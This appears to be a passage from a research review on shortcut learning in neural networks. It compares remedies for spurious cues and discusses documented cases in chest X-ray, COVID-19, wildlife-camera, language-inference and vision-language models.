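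They compared last-layer retraining and Group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious cue and removes it. RR-ClArC penalizes the network for being sensitive to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the true class also changed. If it did not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. They used a network trained on balanced data as the expert. The table gives mean accuracy over the four groups, weighted equally, in percent.

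| Dataset | Before | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, with watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond, with gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17, two hospitals | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

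Squares and the blond-hair task have the same imbalance, but the uncorrected network was close to chance on Squares and far above it on blond hair. Delzer and Bender attribute this to gender being a much more complex cue than background brightness. The largest gain from any remedy was 43 points on Squares and 6 on blond hair. In this comparison, the simple planted cue exaggerated both the harm and the benefit of the remedies. Camelyon17 is a counterexample, because a real difference in staining did almost as much harm there as the planted brightness, although the researchers had raised the staining's match with the label to 98%.

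CFKD came first on four of these five datasets and second on the other, so its advantage mostly carried over, but the order of the other methods did not. Last-layer retraining was the weakest method on Squares and the second best on Follicles. The amount of data probably matters more here than whether the cue was planted, because the balanced set for retraining had 32 images for Squares and 372 for Follicles. In a second version of Camelyon17, with only one small group, retraining was best and neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD gave any improvement.

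Tuning was the main practical obstacle. With two tuning images in a minority group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5. Suppose a network that classifies 40% of minority images correctly is trained with 20 different settings. If the results were independent, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one setting got both tuning images right, and the researchers would then pick a setting that had succeeded mostly by luck.

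Delzer and Bender saw the effect when they varied the layer at which P-ClArC removes the cue. On Squares, the layer with the best tuning score also had the best test score. On one version of the blond-hair task, removing the cue at the first layer gave the best tuning score, but removing it at the sixth gave the best test score. Two images can adequately represent a group of squares, which hardly differ, but not the variety of blond men. A remedy tuned on a simple planted dataset will therefore look more dependable than it is.

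The groups were also easier to find with the planted cue. Delzer and Bender clustered images by which parts had influenced the network's decision. This recovered the groups in Squares almost perfectly but did not recover them at all for blond hair, where the images clustered by background color instead. Background color apparently also correlated with hair color in the small sample. Most remedies need group labels, so a test on Squares leaves out the hardest step in using them, which is finding the groups.

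### What a direct validation would look like

*Are Synthetic Corruptions a Reliable Proxy for Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) evaluated many models that label every part of a street scene. It compared their scores on photographs with artificial damage, such as simulated fog or noise, with their scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and poor light. The correlations in mean class accuracy were between 0.78 and 0.86, so a developer could usually pick a good model for real weather by using the artificial images.

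No test of remedies does the same for planted shortcuts. Bell and colleagues come closest, but they compare training methods on benchmarks with different cues and different tasks, so either difference could explain a low correlation. A matching test would hold the task and the kind of cue fixed. Researchers could take a few hundred varied models and measure how much accuracy each loses on images of animals pasted onto the wrong background and on unedited photographs of the same animals in unusual places. The unedited photographs could come from CounterAnimal, which includes polar bears on grass.

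Even a high correlation would show only that the benchmark ranks models correctly. If every model lost about 40 points on the pasted images and 4 to 6 on the real ones, in the same order, the benchmark would be good for choosing a model but would still overstate the harm about eightfold.

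## Documented shortcuts in hospitals, wildlife cameras, text and vision-language models

Without a matched test, the closest natural counterparts to planted shortcuts are model failures that researchers traced to cues already in the data. The best-documented cases involve chest X-rays.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They scored each network by the probability that it rates a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

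A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, because about 92% of those with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without it. Within a single site, where knowing the hospital can't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

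Networks can easily recognize which hospital an image came from. Another network trained by Zech and colleagues named the right hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark a patient's left or right side were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. Zech and colleagues suspect that it also used subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images. A network could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error. The researchers did not notice until they reviewed images by hand that the two used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency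 images with inverted colors.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 exaggerates the harm from this shortcut. Networks trained at only one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 on the Indiana images, so the network trained on both did no worse there. Much of the fall came from losing an advantage that existed only in the mixed test set. Zech and colleagues estimated the harm more accurately by selecting training images, without editing any, so that the pneumonia rate differed between the hospitals by a chosen amount.

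| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Score on new images from both | Score on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal pneumonia rates raised the score on the familiar hospitals by up to 16 points and lowered the Indiana score by up to 9. A developer who tested only on the familiar hospitals would choose the network that did worst in Indiana. The size of the harm is uncertain, however, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score is 0.552 to 0.730 for the worst network and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

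Simplicity bias does not necessarily explain this reliance. In the unselected images, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so even a learner with no preference for simple cues would use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is dangerous until treated, usually with a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labeled the test images for drains. Of the test images with a collapsed lung, 80% showed a drain. The network scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without,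 compared with 0.87 overall. When it flagged a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

Patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had warned that a network relying on drains could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. They also pointed out that such a network might do well at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere use drains. The drain would then look like a useful cue in a survey of accuracy on familiar and shifted data.

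The drain may not account for the whole gap, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the cases with drains to have better labels. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the NIH labels come from radiology reports that nobody checked against each image, and some images taken after treatment still carry a positive label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found a gap of similar size where they did not suspect a shortcut. A network that classified bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal scored 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, which has subtle signs and poor labels.

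*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence by changing how common the drains are. It found that networks detected collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex than in the other when the X-rays had their natural mix of drains, but the difference was no longer significant when drains were balanced. The paper concludes that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap between men and women that earlier studies reported.

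Even so, the network depended less on the drain than Shah and colleagues' networks did on the digit. It still scored 0.77 without a drain, while theirs fell to about 0.50 with shuffled digits. The two tests are not strictly comparable, though.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

A natural cue can be as reliable as a planted one. Early in the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors using positive X-rays that all came from one collection and negative X-rays that all came from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly, as the digit does in the Dominoes images.

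DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. Its positive training images were 408 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and its negatives came from NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

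DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the network used. Maps of influential pixels often highlighted the left-right markers, image edges and shoulder position. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the network may also have learned some real signs of disease.

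They also tested other explanations for the drop. It persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and it did not shrink when they used simpler models, including a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. That suggests the cues were simple in roughly Shah and colleagues' sense, at least for a pretrained network. Because the cues were fully redundant with the disease, this is also the natural-data case in which a preference for easy cues is most plausible as the cause of the drop.

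The drop in accuracy at new hospitals may understate how much detectors rely on shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at unfamiliar hospitals as at familiar ones, and differences in patient position also carried over between the two datasets. Some of a detector's remaining accuracy could therefore come from these cues.

DeGrave and colleagues measured this harm in tests, not in patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of such detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one detector had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors or only researchers used it.

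COVID-19 datasets did not all have the same flaws. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an early dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

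### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, the paper that contained the photographs of cows on beaches, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) also tested how well a network recognizes animals at wildlife cameras in new places. They trained it on images from ten cameras in the American Southwest and tested it on the same cameras and on nine others in the region. The species were the same, but each camera had its own mix of them, so the scene gave some information about which animal was likely.

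The network misclassified 19.1% of the animals at familiar cameras and 41.0% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%, which narrowed the gap from 21.9 to 11.5 percentage points.

The background probably contributed to the loss, but this test cannot isolate its effect. Cropping removes most of the scenery, but it also makes the animal larger, which helped at familiar cameras too. The remaining gap may reflect lighting, camera angle or equipment, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so Beery and colleagues think it probably does not explain the loss. They did not swap backgrounds or measure how well a location predicts the species.

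Accuracy falls more when a model is used farther from where it was trained. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, and they blame both new backgrounds and species that the network has never seen. Only the backgrounds can be a shortcut. In Miller and colleagues' survey, models that did better at familiar cameras usually did better at new ones, which can be true even when every model does much worse at new cameras.

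### Phrases that give away the answer

Text can contain cues that predict the label almost perfectly. In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The SNLI dataset has about 550,000 training pairs. The first sentence in each pair is a photo caption, and a paid worker wrote the second to fit a given label. An easy way to contradict a caption about a boy in a pool is to write that nobody is in a pool.

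Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted how often certain phrases in the second sentences appear with particular labels. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always with the label "contradiction". "Tall human" appears 587 times, nearly always with "neutral". "Is sleeping" appears 3,737 times, 86% of them with "contradiction". A small language model that saw only the second sentence was right 61.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The same kind of model was right 89.4% of the time when it saw both sentences.

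These phrases are as predictive as the digit in the Dominoes images but much rarer. "Nobody is" occurs in about 0.3% of the training pairs, whereas every Dominoes image has a digit. A model that relied on this phrase alone would gain almost nothing. The harm must come from many phrases together, most of which predict the label imperfectly.

To measure the harm, Román Jaimes selected 468 pairs with the strongest cues and had a language model rewrite the first sentence of each so that the right answer changed. The second sentence, which contained the cue, stayed the same. Accuracy on the original and rewritten pairs together was 81.6%, down from 89.4% on ordinary pairs. The model got both versions right in 63.5% of cases, so it classified at least that share of the rewritten pairs correctly despite the misleading cue. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, ignored the photograph completely.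 The rewritten sentences may contain mistakes or odd wording, although they were screened by two language models (including the one that wrote them) and by hand.

### Errors of vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Developers pretrain them on so much varied data that nobody can list all the cues they might have learned. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's errors and looked for the cues that caused them.

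The team gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then judged that 1,717 of these errors came from spurious cues. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining in a sunny scene. Two team members accepted 194 of the 1,717. For each accepted case, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The team kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 cases, each with its original question and ten generated ones.

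Some of the 124 may have passed by chance. If a model is right about 70% of the time with or without the cue, testing it on ten pictures of each kind will produce a drop of 30 points or more about 11% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, at least one will show that drop about 30% of the time.

The best of the 15 models tested got 37.9% of the original questions right, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The low scores are partly due to selection, because GPT-4o had got every original question wrong, much as ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The best model scored 51.5% on the generated pictures. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

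Yang, Lee and colleagues also tested whether retraining on some cues improves accuracy on others. They retrained two models on about 70% of the cases and tested them on cases with cues that were not in the retraining set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Extra training | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
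| Original questions with other cues | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated pictures with other cues | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can learn a general skill of ignoring distracting cues. But the cue suggests the wrong answer in every such training picture, so a model could instead learn to avoid the obvious answer. That would help with unseen misleading cues and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. At these rates, the retrained Qwen is more accurate overall only if more than about 24% of questions contain misleading cues, and the retrained Llama only if more than about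 30% do.

### Visible and invisible cues

| Case | Cue | Strength in the data | Can people see it? | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Hospital | Pneumonia in 34.2% of images at one hospital, 1.2% at the other | Markers yes, most of the rest no | Score of 0.931 fell to 0.815 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | In 80% of positive cases | Yes | 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without |
| COVID-19 | Collection the image came from | Always right | Markers and position yes, sharpness and contrast often no | Half of predictive performance |
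| Wildlife | Camera location | Not measured | Yes | Errors rose from 19% to 41% |
| Language inference | Telltale phrases | Up to 100%, but each is rare | Yes | Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 81.6% |
| SpuriVerse | Objects and scenes | Not measured | Yes | Best score 37.9% on selected errors |

Like planted shortcuts, drains, phrases and umbrellas are cues that a person can point to. A hospital's signature is spread over most of the image and is obvious only to a network. It is highly available, so it may count as simple for the network, but none of these studies measured how complex their cues were. Cues that people can't see are also harder to guard against. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard check, which compares accuracy across categories in patients' records, misses failures caused by image properties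 that nobody recorded.

The strongest cues in the table came from how people assembled the data. Researchers created the COVID-19 cue by combining two collections, and workers created the SNLI phrases by writing whatever most easily fit each label. These cues are natural in that nobody intended them, but more careful collection could have avoided them. Drains and camera backgrounds are harder to avoid because they come from medical practice and the landscape. The drain was less reliable than the COVID-19 cue.

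### Why case reports cannot give a rate

These cases show that the planted pattern does occur outside the laboratory. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, because researchers seldom publish papers about models that use a harmless cue. Suppose that 1,000 models rely on spurious cues and 100 of them fail badly as a result. If researchers write up 50 of the failures and 5 of the 900 harmless cases, about 91% of the published cases will be failures, although only 10% of the models failed.

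Two of the studies report how many cases they searched. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals and found significantly worse performance at the unfamiliar one in three. Two of the three networks had trained on data from a single hospital, so some of those losses cannot come from differences between hospitals in the training data. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker, and its labels were more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

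SpuriVerse's 124 confirmed cases come from a much larger pool, making up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of the questions. The true share is probably higher, because the search discarded any case that GPT-4o did not itself attribute to a spurious cue and would have missed cues that neither GPT-4o nor a person could name. The count also excludes questions that the model answered correctly because of a spurious cue.
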